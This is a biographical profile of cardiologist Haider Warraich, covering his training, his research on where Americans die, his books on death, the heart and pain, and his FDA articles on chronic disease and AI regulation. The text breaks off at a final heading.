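# Haider Warraich: cardiologist, author and former FDA senior clinical adviser

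## Who is Haider Warraich, and how did he become a heart failure cardiologist?

Haider Warraich is a cardiologist who specialises in heart failure, a chronic condition in which the heart pumps too weakly, or fills too poorly, to meet the body's needs. Since December 2024 he has been a programme manager at the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds high-risk health research. He runs its ADVOCATE programme, which aims to build AI agents that treat heart failure patients. Before joining ARPA-H, he advised the commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He has also written three non-fiction books on medicine.

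The profile *Haider Javed Warraich MD* on Doximity, a professional network for doctors, gives the dates of each stage of his training. ARPA-H's biography, *Haider Warraich*, gives the month he joined the agency.

| Dates | Role | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Class of 2009 | Medical degree | Aga Khan University, Pakistan |
| 2011–2014 | Residency in internal medicine | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston |
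| About 2014–2015 | Staff physician, and instructor at Harvard Medical School | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center |
| 2015–2018 | Fellowship in cardiovascular disease | Duke University Hospital, North Carolina |
| 2018–2019 | Fellowship in advanced heart failure and transplant cardiology | Duke University Hospital |
| From 2019 | Associate director or director of the heart failure programme (accounts differ) | VA Boston Healthcare System, part of the federal health service for military veterans |
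| From September 2019 | Associate physician, cardiovascular medicine | Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston |
| From 2019 | Instructor, later assistant professor | Harvard Medical School |
| September 2023 to 2024 | Senior clinical adviser for chronic disease | FDA |
| From December 2024 | Programme manager | ARPA-H |

Sources disagree about Warraich's title at VA Boston. Doximity and a biography from about 2022 by his publisher, Roli Books, list him as associate director of the heart failure programme, while ARPA-H calls him the programme's former director. European Medical Journal's podcast page *Heartbeats and High Achievements* uses both titles and adds that he led the advanced heart failure programme as associate director. That role may explain the discrepancy, though a later promotion would explain it equally well. VA Boston Healthcare System's *Heart Failure & Cardiomyopathy Program*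 now lists Monica Ahluwalia as director.

It is unclear which university post he holds now, if any. The Heart Failure Society of America's page *Haider Warraich, MD* lists him as an assistant professor at Northwestern University's medical school in Chicago, with no start date. ARPA-H describes his Harvard post as past and mentions no later university post, so the society's page is the only source for the Northwestern one. He was still practising as a cardiologist in September 2026, according to an ARPA-H press release.

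### From Karachi to Duke

Warraich grew up in Pakistan and went to medical school at Aga Khan University in Karachi. He was still in training when Qureshi (2014) interviewed him in *Featured Alumnus* for the university's North American alumni association. He said he owed his interest in research entirely to the university, where he had worked with the researcher Anita Zaidi as a student. He believed his research had helped him win a residency at a prestigious hospital.

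Residency is paid hospital training in which new medical graduates work long hours treating patients under supervision to learn a specialty. In internal medicine, the general medicine of adults, it takes three years in the United States. Warraich told Qureshi that in his first year he did little besides work, eat and sleep, and had little idea of what was going on around him. Later he spent part of a winter at Dana-Farber, a Boston cancer centre, on a team that looked after many patients close to death. They had often travelled a long way hoping for a good outcome, though their disease made one very unlikely. Warraich came to think that this hope was leading many of them into more procedures and more disappointment, and he wrote a newspaper essay about it. He was already interested in how people die before he applied to train in cardiology.

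After residency he stayed on at Beth Israel Deaconess as a staff physician and was an instructor at Harvard. ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, lists both posts without dates, but they fit only between the end of his residency in 2014 and his arrival at Duke in 2015.

After residency, Warraich trained as a specialist through two fellowships at Duke, three years in general cardiology and then one in advanced heart failure and transplantation. He is board certified in internal medicine, cardiovascular disease and advanced heart failure. He returned to Boston in 2019, ten years after finishing medical school.

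Warraich took the FDA post in September 2023. Gingery (2023) reported the move on September 18 in *Califf Hires New US FDA Senior Advisor, But Duties Seem Vague*. Brigham and Women's Hospital announced that he would continue his clinical work there while working at the FDA.

### What a heart failure specialist does

A general cardiologist sees heart attacks, faulty valves and rhythm problems as well as failing hearts, while a heart failure specialist concentrates on the last group. At VA Boston, the team starts with drugs tailored to each patient. The next step is implanted devices, such as defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, and resynchronisation devices, which pace the heart so that its two sides beat together. For end-stage disease, surgeons can implant a left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps the weakened left side of the heart move blood, either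 as a lasting treatment or to keep the patient alive until a transplant. The specialists also assess who is a candidate for a new heart.

Most of the daily work is lower on the treatment ladder, with drugs, and the difficulty is dosing them. According to Hodson (2026) in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, patients need four classes of medicine. The doctor introduces them and raises the doses over months, checking kidney function, other blood results and blood pressure at each step. Doctors go slowly because the drugs that protect the heart can also lower blood pressure too far, and some can raise potassium or strain the kidneys. A small first dose gives the body time to adjust and reveals problems while the doctor can still reduce or stop the drug. Rahul Deo, a physician and co-founder of Atman Health, which has a contract under ADVOCATE, warns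 that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

All of this takes repeated contact with a clinic, which many patients do not get. According to Atman, only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four drug classes. The company sells a remedy for this gap, so it has a strong incentive to choose a striking figure. The measure is also strict, since some patients cannot tolerate target doses, and it excludes patients who benefit considerably from half-doses of all four drugs. Even with a generous allowance for both points, 1% is very low for treatments whose value is undisputed.

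### Why cardiology, and who goes without

In Pesheva's *5 Questions With a Cardiologist and Author* (2023), an interview for Harvard Medical School's magazine, Warraich gave two reasons for choosing cardiology. He is from Pakistan, which, like South Asia generally, has some of the highest rates of heart disease in the world. He also said that cardiology was making advances nobody was telling the public about, and that he wanted to witness those stories and perhaps change how some of them ended.

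Pesheva also asked what medicine still gets wrong about the heart. Warraich had already said that doctors have very few ways to reverse damage to heart muscle. This time he answered that cardiology has more tools for prevention and treatment than almost any other field, but most of the people who need them are not getting them. He said women, Black Americans, people in rural areas, people in poverty and people who do not speak English are more likely to miss out. He concluded that heart disease is "increasingly more an economic condition than a medical one."

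American cardiologists largely agree on the first half of that. Manesh Patel, the new president of the American Heart Association, built his presidential address in November 2026 on much the same complaint, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *American Heart Association President Manesh Patel calls on cardiovascular community* (2026). The second half, on causes, is more open to argument, and Warraich's own emphasis has shifted. In ARPA-H's September 2026 release he said that too often the barrier is not the medicine but access to a clinician who can guide the care. The evidence for a shortage is good. Hodson cites a 2024 analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of 3,143 US counties, or 46%. But a shortage of clinicians is a different problem from an economic condition and needs a different remedy. It may explain why a rural patient goes untreated, but not why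 a woman in Boston, with several teaching hospitals in reach, is less likely than a man to get a proven drug.

Warraich had studied the rural part of this himself. He was last author of *Rural-Urban Differences in Cardiovascular Mortality in the US, 1999-2017* (Cross, Mehra and colleagues, 2020), which compared deaths from cardiovascular disease in rural and urban areas. Robert Califf, a co-author, took Warraich on as an adviser three years later, when Califf was FDA commissioner.

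### Palliative care and the research on where people die

Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress in serious illness, whether or not the disease itself is being treated. For someone with heart failure, it adds help with breathlessness, pain and exhaustion, and an early conversation about what the patient would want if the drugs and devices stopped working. Hospice is narrower, because its staff keep a dying person comfortable and do not treat the terminal disease, according to *When home is not the best place to die*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Cancer doctors took up this kind of care well before heart doctors did, and in Medical Xpress' *More patients with cardiovascular disease now die at home than in the hospital* (2019), Warraich described cardiology as lagging behind other specialties on end-of-life care.

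He has published a great deal, on this and other subjects. Qureshi counted 34 indexed papers in March 2014, and ARPA-H now puts the total at over 175. The best known is a short letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of December 2019, which he wrote with Sarah Cross, then a graduate student at Duke. They took nearly 35.2 million natural deaths in the United States from 2003 to 2017 and sorted them by where the person died. HealthDay (2019) reported the results:

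| Place of death | 2003 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 39.7% | 29.8% |
| Home | 23.8% | 30.7% |
| Nursing facility | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Hospice facility | 0.2% | 8.3% |

More Americans were dying at home than in hospitals for the first time since the early twentieth century. Younger people, women, and racial and ethnic minorities had lower odds of dying at home. Cancer patients had the highest odds, and people with dementia were the most likely to die in a nursing facility. Warraich welcomed the trend, saying in *More Americans are dying at home rather than in hospitals*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY, that death had become "overly medicalized" over the past century and that the figures showed a turn away from that.

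The fall in hospital deaths is large and hard to doubt. The crossover is less certain, because home led by less than one percentage point. In official figures for the following year, *QuickStats* (2020), the hospital was still ahead, with 35.1% of deaths against 31.4% at home. The official count includes deaths from accidents and violence, which Cross and Warraich left out. The two counts probably also differ in which deaths they class as hospital deaths. The four places in the letter account for only about 90% of deaths in 2017, and in a companion study the same researchers put people who died in an emergency department, or were dead on arrival, into a residual group. If the official statisticians counted such deaths as hospital deaths, that would explain most of the gap. Some assisted living centres may also have been recorded as homes, which Cross and Warraich could not check.

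The companion study, on deaths from cardiovascular disease, dealt with Warraich's own field. In *Trends and Factors Associated with Place of Death Among Individuals with Cardiovascular Disease*, Cross, Kaufman and Warraich (2019) used the same national records for the same years, then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. Healio's *CVD deaths at home increased from 2003 to 2017* (2019) gives the number of deaths as 12,365,572. The share at home rose from 21.3% to 30.9%, while the share in hospital fell from 36.5% to 27.3%, and home overtook hospital in 2014. Here too, the order depends on the residual group, which made up about 15% of the deaths in 2017. If a quarter of that group were counted as hospital deaths, the hospital share would again be larger than the home share.

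The differences between groups depend less on that boundary. Black patients had 29% higher odds than white patients of dying in hospital and 16% lower odds of dying at home. Hispanic patients had 49% higher odds of a hospital death. Over the fifteen years, the gap in hospital deaths between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients narrowed from 10.2 to 7.8 percentage points, while the gap between Black and white patients widened slightly, from 4.9 to 5.3. The type of disease mattered more than these group differences. The odds of dying in hospital were more than twice as high for people who died of a stroke as for those with blocked coronary arteries, presumably because strokes often kill within days of an emergency admission.

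Warraich told Medical Xpress that the records cannot show whether any of these people died where they wanted to, what their last weeks were like, or whether they had hospice care at home. Someone who spent a month in intensive care and went home for the final afternoon is counted as a death at home. Warraich does not consider such a case a failure, and told Healio that even a short time at home has value to patients. But because the count includes such cases, a rising share of home deaths is weak evidence of less aggressive treatment beforehand.

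Cross, Kaufman, Warraich and colleagues applied the same approach to dementia in *Trends and Factors Associated with Place of Death for Individuals with Dementia* (2020). Warraich's more recent work examines care more directly. Doximity lists a January 2025 paper, with Warraich as first author, on whether palliative care consultations are associated with milder symptoms and less use of health services in patients whose hearts fill poorly. The pandemic interrupted the trend he and Cross had described, pushing deaths back into hospitals for a time. The move towards home and hospice has since resumed among older Americans with heart disease, according to *Demographics and disparities in cardiomyopathy and ischemic heart disease mortality among U.S. adults* (2026).

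More deaths at home also mean more work for families, who may have to give the drugs, lift the patient and manage the nights alone. Warraich told Healio that cardiologists should find out what support patients have at home and involve their caregivers. He told the AAMC that hospices are paid very little and, without more support, cannot take on the sicker patients who want to die at home.

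## What do his books and newspaper articles argue?

Warraich started out as a novelist, writing *Auras of the Jinn* at medical school in Karachi. He finished it in the summer of 2006, and an Indian publisher distributed it in India and Pakistan. By 2014, he told Qureshi, he had not written fiction in years. Reviewers had harshly criticized his research manuscripts, and he came to value a precision he had not needed in fiction. He called the result a happy marriage of storytelling and analysis, because facts inform readers but a story gets a more primal response. In 2023 he told Pesheva that his greatest inspiration was Leonardo da Vinci, who worked across art and science, and that writing had taught him to notice what a moment means in a patient's life.

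Each of his three non-fiction books mixes medical history, research findings and stories about patients. Reviewers mostly liked the mixture, but several of their objections were to passages where a good story or a neat historical parallel led him to claim more than his evidence supported.

### *Modern Death* (2017)

St. Martin's Press published *Modern Death* in February 2017, while Warraich was a cardiology fellow at Duke. He argues that medicine has greatly lengthened life but has also made dying "more harrowing and prolonged", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's 2016 review of the book. He wants doctors and families to talk openly about death, and patients to have more control over how they die.

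Warraich begins *Modern Death* with cells. Healthy bodies constantly lose cells through apoptosis, an orderly self-destruction, and a cell that fails to die on time can do as much harm as one that dies too soon. Jenkins (2017), reviewing the book for the newsletter Shelf Awareness, points out the analogy with people. It is only an analogy, since a cell has no interests to weigh against the body's.

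The history that follows is more reliable. Scheid (2017) summarises *Modern Death* chapter by chapter in a review for the Texas Heart Institute Journal. Three hundred years ago aristocrats and peasants died of the same causes at similar rates, but in the United States today wealth and social class heavily influence when people die and of what. Warraich then turns to resuscitation. Only 2% of chronically ill elderly people who receive it are alive six months later, and doctors rarely want it for themselves.

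His central case is that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey who fell into a coma in 1975. Her parents wanted her taken off a ventilator, but her doctors refused. In 1976 the state's supreme court sided with the parents, and Warraich argues that the ruling brought patients and families into decisions that doctors had made alone.

Families now had a say, but they often did not know what the patient would have wanted. In an annotation of *Modern Death* for New York University's medical humanities database, Carter (2018) summarizes Warraich's argument that living wills, in which people record their wishes in advance, are often no help. Relatives disagree, and whoever decides may apply their own values instead of the patient's. Warraich also discusses Nancy Cruzan, a Missouri woman in a persistent vegetative state who was fed through a tube. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4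 that Missouri could demand clear and convincing evidence of Cruzan's own wishes, and the tube was removed only after a state judge had heard new testimony. Carter mistakenly writes that the Supreme Court allowed the removal, which obscures how well the case fits Warraich's point about the difficulty of knowing what a patient would have wanted.

His most contentious claim is about assisted death. Law and medical ethics separate withdrawing life support, which lets the disease kill the patient, from assisted suicide, in which the patient takes a lethal drug, and euthanasia, in which a doctor gives it. Warraich argues that these are much less distinct than people believe, and that patients should have a right to a physician's help in ending their suffering. He writes that on many nights he agreed to requests to "double up on the morphine drip" until the heart monitor went flat. This is good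 evidence that the boundary is blurred in practice, but it does not show whether the rules should be loosened or tightened. A reader who thinks a doctor's intention is what matters could take the same passage as a reason to monitor morphine use more closely.

Kirkus Reviews called *Modern Death* an important contribution, and Jenkins found it convincing. Scheid admired its vigour and authentic voice and found its medical facts reliable, but thought it needed serious editing. One of his examples is a contradiction about Warraich's own research subject. Warraich writes that most people died in hospital in the 1950s, but that by the mid-1970s "a complete reversal" had left more than two-thirds dying there.

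In *Faith and How We Die*, a review in the Christian magazine *Sojourners*, the reviewer raises a more basic doubt about whether ignorance of modern dying is really the core of the problem, and whether people fear death more than ever, as Warraich asserts. He cannot know that people fear death more now, because nobody surveyed those fears in the eighteenth century. Calling modern dying "prolonged" is easy to defend, but calling it "more harrowing" is not, given how people died before doctors had morphine or antibiotics.

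### *State of the Heart* (2019)

Warraich's second non-fiction book, *State of the Heart*, came out on July 23, 2019, according to Kirkus Reviews. The catalogue entry from NNLM, the US network of medical libraries, also gives 2019 and names St. Martin's Press as the publisher. Roli Books' author biography dates the book to 2017, which must be an error, because a newspaper note from March 2019 still called it forthcoming.

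According to the publisher, Macmillan, Warraich argues in *State of the Heart* that the golden age of heart science is only beginning and that new treatments are changing what counts as life and death. He traces the study of the heart from the ancient Egyptians and Greeks through the Arab scholars who advanced medicine while Europe stagnated. He then explains how salt affects blood pressure and how fatty deposits in the arteries lead to heart attacks. Schlow Library's chapter list shows that later chapters cover stents (small tubes that hold arteries open), women's hearts, and the links between heart disease and cancer.

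The implanted pump is his clearest example of medicine changing the definition of life. He observes that when people who live with these pumps become very ill, they sometimes need a mechanic rather than a doctor. Many have no pulse that anyone can feel, so one of the oldest signs of life no longer applies to them.

Women's heart disease is another main theme. According to Kirkus Reviews, he criticizes how little research there has been on it and the social roles that lead many women to look after others before themselves. Macmillan overstates the difference when it describes the disease as "diametrically different" in women. Heart attacks without a badly blocked artery are more common in women than in men, but most women who have a heart attack do have a blockage.

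The book is more a survey than a polemic, and reviewers found less to argue with. Kirkus Reviews praised Warraich's vivid stories and complained only that the prose was sometimes too casual. A librarian's blog post, Library Comic's *Book Review*, singles out the passages on double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real treatment. Warraich warns there that people believe anecdotes too easily. The warning is odd in a book that persuades largely through stories, though the two are compatible as long as the stories illustrate what trials have already established. He found it harder to limit stories to that role in his next book, where he had fewer trials to draw on and was himself one of the patients.

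### *The Song of Our Scars* (2022)

*The Song of Our Scars*, which Basic Books published in April 2022, is partly about a back injury Warraich suffered while bench-pressing weights at medical school. The pain lasted for years and ended his hopes of becoming a surgeon. He told Williams (2022), in *One-fifth of American adults live with chronic pain*, that he could not have written the book without that experience.

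Warraich argues that pain is a cultural experience as well as a physical sensation, and that medicine has done great harm by treating only the sensation. Publishers Weekly's review *The Song of Our Scars* (2022) describes how he divides the experience into three parts. Nociception is the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus, pain is the meaning a person gives to the sensation, and suffering is how the person interprets that meaning. Undark's *Book Review* (2022) gives his evidence that nociception and pain can each occur without the other. Some soldiers with terrible wounds reported no pain, perhaps from relief at leaving the battlefield, while people who have lost a leg can still feel agony in it.

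Warraich disagrees most sharply with ordinary medical teaching about chronic pain, usually defined as pain lasting more than three months. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Pain?*, an extract from the book, he calls acute and chronic pain "entirely distinct phenomena". Acute pain travels up the spinal cord from an injury, but chronic pain, he writes, often comes down from the brain with no trigger below, and resembles a traumatic memory that keeps returning after the injury has healed.

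Other writers on pain accept much of this. Laura Kolbe, a doctor who discussed the book in The New York Review of Books in June 2022, writes that in chronic pain, nerves fire repeatedly at a small disturbance and brain activity is quite unlike that of acute pain. But "entirely distinct" is too strong, because an arthritic hip can send signals for twenty years, and the pain often eases once a surgeon replaces the joint. Warraich was more measured in Scientific American on September 8, 2022, where the summary of *It's Time To Rethink the Origins of Pain* describes chronic pain as biochemical but also psychological.

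He uses "cultural" to mean both that circumstances change what people feel and that power and prejudice affect whose pain gets treated. Hunger during a religious fast, for example, is different from the hunger of someone who cannot afford a meal. His best example of unequal treatment is a study of about a million American children with appendicitis, which a scan can confirm and which doctors agree calls for strong pain relief. In Crooked Media's *Pain points with Dr. Haidar Warraich* (2022), a podcast interview, he said that a Black child's chance of getting an opioid was a fifth of a white child's, after the researchers had adjusted for other factors. Because the diagnosis was not in doubt, the gap is hard to explain by differences in the children's illness.

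#### What follows for opioids

Warraich had already made his case in The New York Times on March 16, 2019, in "Is Pain a Sensation or an Emotion?", which Gulf News reprinted in full. In the 1990s American medical organisations promoted pain as a "fifth vital sign", to be checked like blood pressure, just as long-acting opioids such as OxyContin arrived. Doctors thought they could now both measure pain and treat it. He wrote that using opioids for chronic pain might well be the worst medical mistake of the era, though he accepted that they help many patients with acute pain from injuries, surgery or cancer.

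In the book he places this in a longer history. Doctors gave morphine to wounded soldiers in the American Civil War, the German company Bayer later sold heroin as a less habit-forming substitute, and OxyContin followed. He told Crooked Media that drug marketers and medical schools had spent decades citing a five-sentence letter in a medical journal as proof that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted. He also blamed the FDA, which he joined about seventeen months after the interview, for letting the OxyContin label suggest, without evidence, that the drug was less addictive than other opioids.

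His main evidence on whether opioids work is the SPACE trial, run by the federal health service for veterans. Researchers randomly assigned 240 people with moderate to severe back or joint pain to opioids or to safer painkillers. After a year, the opioid group's pain was about half a point worse on a ten-point scale. That is strong evidence against starting opioids for this kind of pain. Warraich goes further and says the result shows how opioids reset the body's tolerance of pain. The trial did not test that explanation, although other research suggests opioids can make some people more sensitive to pain.

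He does not conclude that doctors should take everyone off opioids. He told Crooked Media about a study of long-term opioid users in which those who stopped abruptly had a higher risk of suicide, while those whose dose stayed the same or rose had more overdoses. Because there is no good way off the drugs, the decision to start them matters most. He also told Williams that doctors were ordering patients to stop immediately, often without discussing withdrawal or alternatives.

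As alternatives, he favours exercise and a talking treatment called acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people live as fully as they can despite pain instead of trying to control it all the time. In his favourite trial, physiotherapists learned the principles of this therapy and, he told Williams, their patients did "so much better" in fewer sessions. He seems to mean a British trial in people with low back pain. If so, he overstated the benefit, which was small at three months and had disappeared by twelve.

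He is also too confident about placebos. In DuLong's CNN interview with him, *Startling new science reveals the truth about chronic pain*, he credited placebo with three-quarters of the relief that almost any painkiller brings, and attributed the placebo effect to empathy. But people who take a dummy pill in a trial often improve for other reasons, such as having joined when their pain was at its worst. He is more convincing when he complains in the same interview that insurers restrict exercise and therapy but readily approve a patient's tenth procedure.

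#### Objections from patients and doctors

Some people in pain disliked this argument from the start. The day after the New York Times article came out, Morris-Lent (2019) opened a discussion of it, *NYTimes Opinion*, on a patients' forum and accused Warraich of a leap in logic, because opioids may fail against chronic pain without pain being an emotion. The objection is right, since a drug can also fail against a purely physical problem. The failure of opioids therefore adds little to the case for an emotional component, which has to rest on the brain research and the phantom limbs.

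Another member of the forum feared losing a low dose of opioids, the only treatment that made even 35% of normal activity possible. Warraich comes closest to replying when he insists that doctors treat such patients with respect and not cut them off. That addresses the fear, but not the claim that the drug works for this person. The SPACE trial cannot settle that claim either, because its result is an average and the researchers excluded people already taking opioids long term.

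In *Why 'Song of Our Scars' Is Out of Tune*, Janet Kozachek, an artist who lives with several painful disorders, attacks the book's history and accuses Warraich of bending facts to suit "a strident anti-opioid agenda". Her strongest example is his statement that Britain banned opium sales at home except to people of Chinese or Indian origin. She quotes a history of the Opium Wars in which English factory workers queue at the chemist's for penny packets of opium, and she is correct that Victorian chemists sold it freely. She is less convincing on Greek myth. She can find no source for Warraich's story that the goddess Demeter dosed herself with poppy after losing her daughter, but Ovid has Demeter taste poppy during the search, though not overdose on it. These errors weaken the book as history but do not affect the trials.

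The pain specialist Abdul-Ghaaliq Lalkhen, an anaesthetist whose book Kolbe reviewed alongside Warraich's, worries instead that talk of an overlap between pain and distress may convince patients that doctors think the pain is "all in their head". Warraich knows how much patients dread that phrase, but he writes towards the end of his book that pain really is all in our heads, meaning that the brain produces it and can learn to subdue it. He told DuLong that psychological factors make pain worse but "no less real". The biology supports him, but a patient whom doctors have already dismissed may well hear only that the pain is all in their head.

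Vishal Khetpal, reviewing *The Song of Our Scars* for a BMJ medical humanities blog, thought Warraich excelled when writing about pain as a social phenomenon. Undark's reviewer called the book invaluable but worried that his attacks on pill-taking might stigmatise drugs that help people with depression or anxiety. The New York Journal of Books reviewer found his case for changing treatment compelling but his language sometimes inflated, and felt that he kept a safe distance from his own experience as a patient.

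Kolbe makes the most useful criticism, which is that popular science books tend to feature appealing studies instead of the most rigorous ones. For example, Warraich calls a loved one's touch "a potent painkiller" based on an experiment with 22 young, childless heterosexual couples in which the women held hands with their partners.

### Early newspaper articles

Warraich had been writing for newspapers for several years before the first of these books. His first article to attract wide attention appeared in The New York Times in April 2013, the day after the Boston Marathon bombing. According to PRI (2013), he was having lunch with his wife near the finish line and was caught in the stampede. The article is about his fear of becoming a suspect. In an extract in Public Radio East (2013), he describes himself as a Pakistani man in his twenties with dark stubble from long shifts in intensive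 care, and wonders whether he fits the description. Early news reports had mistakenly described a darker-skinned man.

He was on call in intensive care the next day, and a colleague holding his pager fielded constant messages from CNN, the BBC and others. He later told Qureshi that this was the first time a major American outlet had published an account of being a Muslim, but American newspapers had run many such essays after September 2001.

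The Times had already accepted "The Cancer of Optimism", the essay that came out of his winter at Dana-Farber, but printed it afterwards, in May 2013. Warraich argued that doctors mislead dying patients by being too hopeful. His figures, which HotAir's *The cancer of optimism* (2013) reproduces, come from a study of cancer patients and their doctors. The researchers asked the doctors what they would say if a patient insisted on an estimate of survival. The doctors said they would give a frank estimate 37% of the time, no estimate 23% of the time and a figure different from their real one 40% of the time. About 70% of those different figures were too optimistic, or roughly 28% of all cases.

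Warraich blamed false prognoses on films and television, the heroic ideals of medical school, and the affection doctors develop for their patients. He wrote that they lead to treatment that causes needless suffering, pushes families towards bankruptcy and delays palliative care. Much of *Modern Death* is based on this argument, which has held up better than some of his later ones because it depends on so little evidence. Patients who are given a false prognosis cannot choose well, however often or rarely doctors shade the truth.

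In early 2014 he wrote in the same newspaper about doctors who look up their patients on Google before seeing them. A search might turn up something that helps with care, but it can also bias the doctor's judgement with information the patient never chose to share. His books also discuss technology. In the last chapter of *Modern Death*, he encourages doctors to embrace social media to ease the isolation of dying people. The Goodreads description of the Russian edition of *State of the Heart* lists the future of cardiology in the age of AI among the book's subjects.

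## What did he do at the FDA, and what did he say about medical AI?

In September 2023 Warraich became senior clinical adviser for chronic disease to Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner. Brigham and Women's Hospital, where he continued his clinical work, said he would help the agency's leaders and centres develop policy on drugs, devices, nutrition, tobacco and health AI as they affect people with chronic conditions.

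That list covers most of what the FDA regulates, which may be why the duties seemed vague to Gingery. According to a photo caption in the same report, Warraich's knowledge of pain might help the agency fight opioid abuse, but the main articles he wrote while in the post are about other subjects.

The post gave him influence but no authority over products. Staff in the FDA's centres review a company's evidence and decide whether it may sell a drug or device. A commissioner can overrule them, though this is rare. An adviser can only draft, argue and bring people together, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame Warraich for any particular approval. Hilary Marston, the chief medical officer, was the commissioner's main clinical adviser, according to a speaker biography published by PCORI, which funds research comparing treatments. Warraich's articles are easier to judge, but Califf co-signed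 at least three of the four main ones, and readers cannot separate the two men's views.

### Articles on chronic disease

*Addressing the Challenge of Common Chronic Diseases* (Warraich, Marston and Califf, 2024) set out the agenda in the New England Journal of Medicine that February. People take drugs for chronic diseases for decades, but a typical trial lasts a few years, so benefits and harms may appear only after it has ended. According to *FDA officials* (Schneider, 2024), the paper said trials may need to run longer and include a wider range of patients. Researchers could run some of them within ordinary medical care, or partly away from the clinic. The paper also called for more use of surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for outcomes such as strokes.

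Some of these aims conflict. A trial that uses a surrogate gets a result years sooner, but the result can be wrong. Cardiologists learned this in the late 1980s, when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were found to increase deaths. The authors called the search for reliable surrogates urgent because many treatments look good in mid-stage trials and then fail in the large final ones. They also encouraged companies to measure how well patients function and feel. AI had a small part in the plan, mainly to reduce the paperwork of safety monitoring and help evaluate safety reports.

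In April 2024 Warraich wrote about nutrition labelling in Annals of Internal Medicine. The FDA was then developing a label for the front of food packages that would show at a glance how much saturated fat, sodium and added sugar a product contains. It proposed one in January 2025, a few weeks after he left. Labelling is one of the few ways the agency can address chronic disease without relying on doctors, though researchers disagree about how much labels change what people eat.

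Warraich and Califf (2024) addressed fellow cardiologists in *The FDA and the Cardiovascular Community*, published that July in the Journal of the American College of Cardiology. The same month, Califf wrote in *From Awareness to Action* that most patients with chronic diseases do not get the best available treatment, a complaint Warraich has also made in interviews. Califf blamed cost and gaps in the evidence, among other things. Companies can generally win approval for a drug without showing how it compares with rivals or how patients fare in the long run, but doctors need that evidence to choose between treatments. Califf wanted an inexpensive way to collect it once a product is in use. Because the FDA cannot make doctors prescribe a treatment or insurers pay for it, he was largely appealing to others to act.

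### The JAMA paper on AI

*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) also centers on what happens after approval. Warraich wrote it with Califf and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, and it presents the views of all three. JAMA published it online on October 15, 2024, and in print on January 21, 2025, the day after Califf's term ended.

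The FDA approved its first partly AI-enabled device in 1995. The law firm Knobbe Martens identifies it as PAPNET, a neural network meant to prevent misdiagnosis of cervical cancer. According to Axendia's *FDA Shares Approach to Regulating AI* (2024), PAPNET was more accurate than human pathologists, but few laboratories adopted it because it was not cost-effective. By 2024 the FDA had authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them for radiology and cardiology.

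That number is weak evidence that patients are better off. Most such devices reach the market because the company shows they are similar to an existing device, and companies rarely have to prove that patients live longer or feel better. The three authors did not claim that the number shows a benefit to patients, and much of their argument is about how little anyone knows about a device once it is in use.

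They organised the paper around ten concepts, which Sedgwick (2024), a firm that manages product recalls, lists in its summary. They fall into four groups:

| Theme | Concepts | What the authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Coordination within the US and abroad; the pace of change; flexible approaches | Rules that fit with other countries', adapt quickly and vary with risk |
| Checking products | Life cycle management; large language models; the responsibilities of industry | Monitoring where a product is in use, new ways of testing, and companies that take charge of quality |
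| Developing and supplying products | AI in product development; supply chains | Regulators who can evaluate AI used to develop drugs, and AI systems that are less vulnerable to outages |
| Money and market power | Large firms, start-ups and universities; financial returns and health | Ways for small developers to show their products are safe, and a focus on patients' health |

#### Monitoring after release

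A pill is the same in every pharmacy, so one good set of trials can support its use across the country. An AI model's accuracy, however, depends partly on where it is used. Software trained on one hospital's scans may do worse with another hospital's scanner, or with older and sicker patients. It can also get worse in the same hospital after a change in equipment or record-keeping, even if the software itself hasn't changed.

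The authors therefore wanted hospitals to keep testing each model on site for as long as they used it. RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes their comparison with monitoring a patient in intensive care. The comparison shows why a yearly audit is not enough, since a model could give bad advice for months before anyone noticed. It also suggests that the testing would be expensive, because intensive care is among the most expensive care a hospital provides. The authors conceded that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped to do this.

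They suggested starting with low-risk tasks that leave time to check the output, or in fields such as cardiology and oncology, where there is strong evidence about the right decision. In those fields, a hospital can compare a model's recommendation with an established standard. The idea that became ADVOCATE dates from August 2024, two months before the paper appeared.

#### Large language models

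The FDA judges a device against its intended use, the medical purpose the company states when it submits the device. This works well for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, because testers can run it on scans with known answers and count the mistakes. But a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes free text in reply to almost any question, so testers cannot list every question in advance, and often there is no single right answer.

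The FDA had not authorized any device based on such a model when the paper came out. According to MedTech Dive, the authors warned of "unforeseen, emergent consequences" and pointed out that even a model meant only to summarise a doctor's notes can add diagnoses nobody discussed. They wanted special tools for testing these models where people would use them.

The authors did not want to burden clinicians with checking everything the model writes, though that is the obvious alternative. They were right to be wary, because a doctor who has to go back over the whole visit to check a summary saves no time, and may stop checking and miss errors. The FDA may never review a simple note summariser like the one in their example, because in 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of medical software, including much administrative software, from the definition of a device.

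#### AI and money

The authors also warned that developers, insurers and health systems might use AI to improve their finances instead of patients' health. They noted that AI that helps patients may threaten existing jobs and revenue, and could point to preventive services that are currently unprofitable.

A hospital might have to choose between a model that finds more billable diagnoses and one that finds people with untreated high blood pressure. Both may be accurate and safe, but the billing model pays for itself, and device law does not stop the hospital from buying only that one. The FDA does not decide what insurers pay for. Warraich and his coauthors called for an "intentional focus on health outcomes", which is a reasonable aim, but the agency has few ways to enforce it.

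### Could any regulator keep up?

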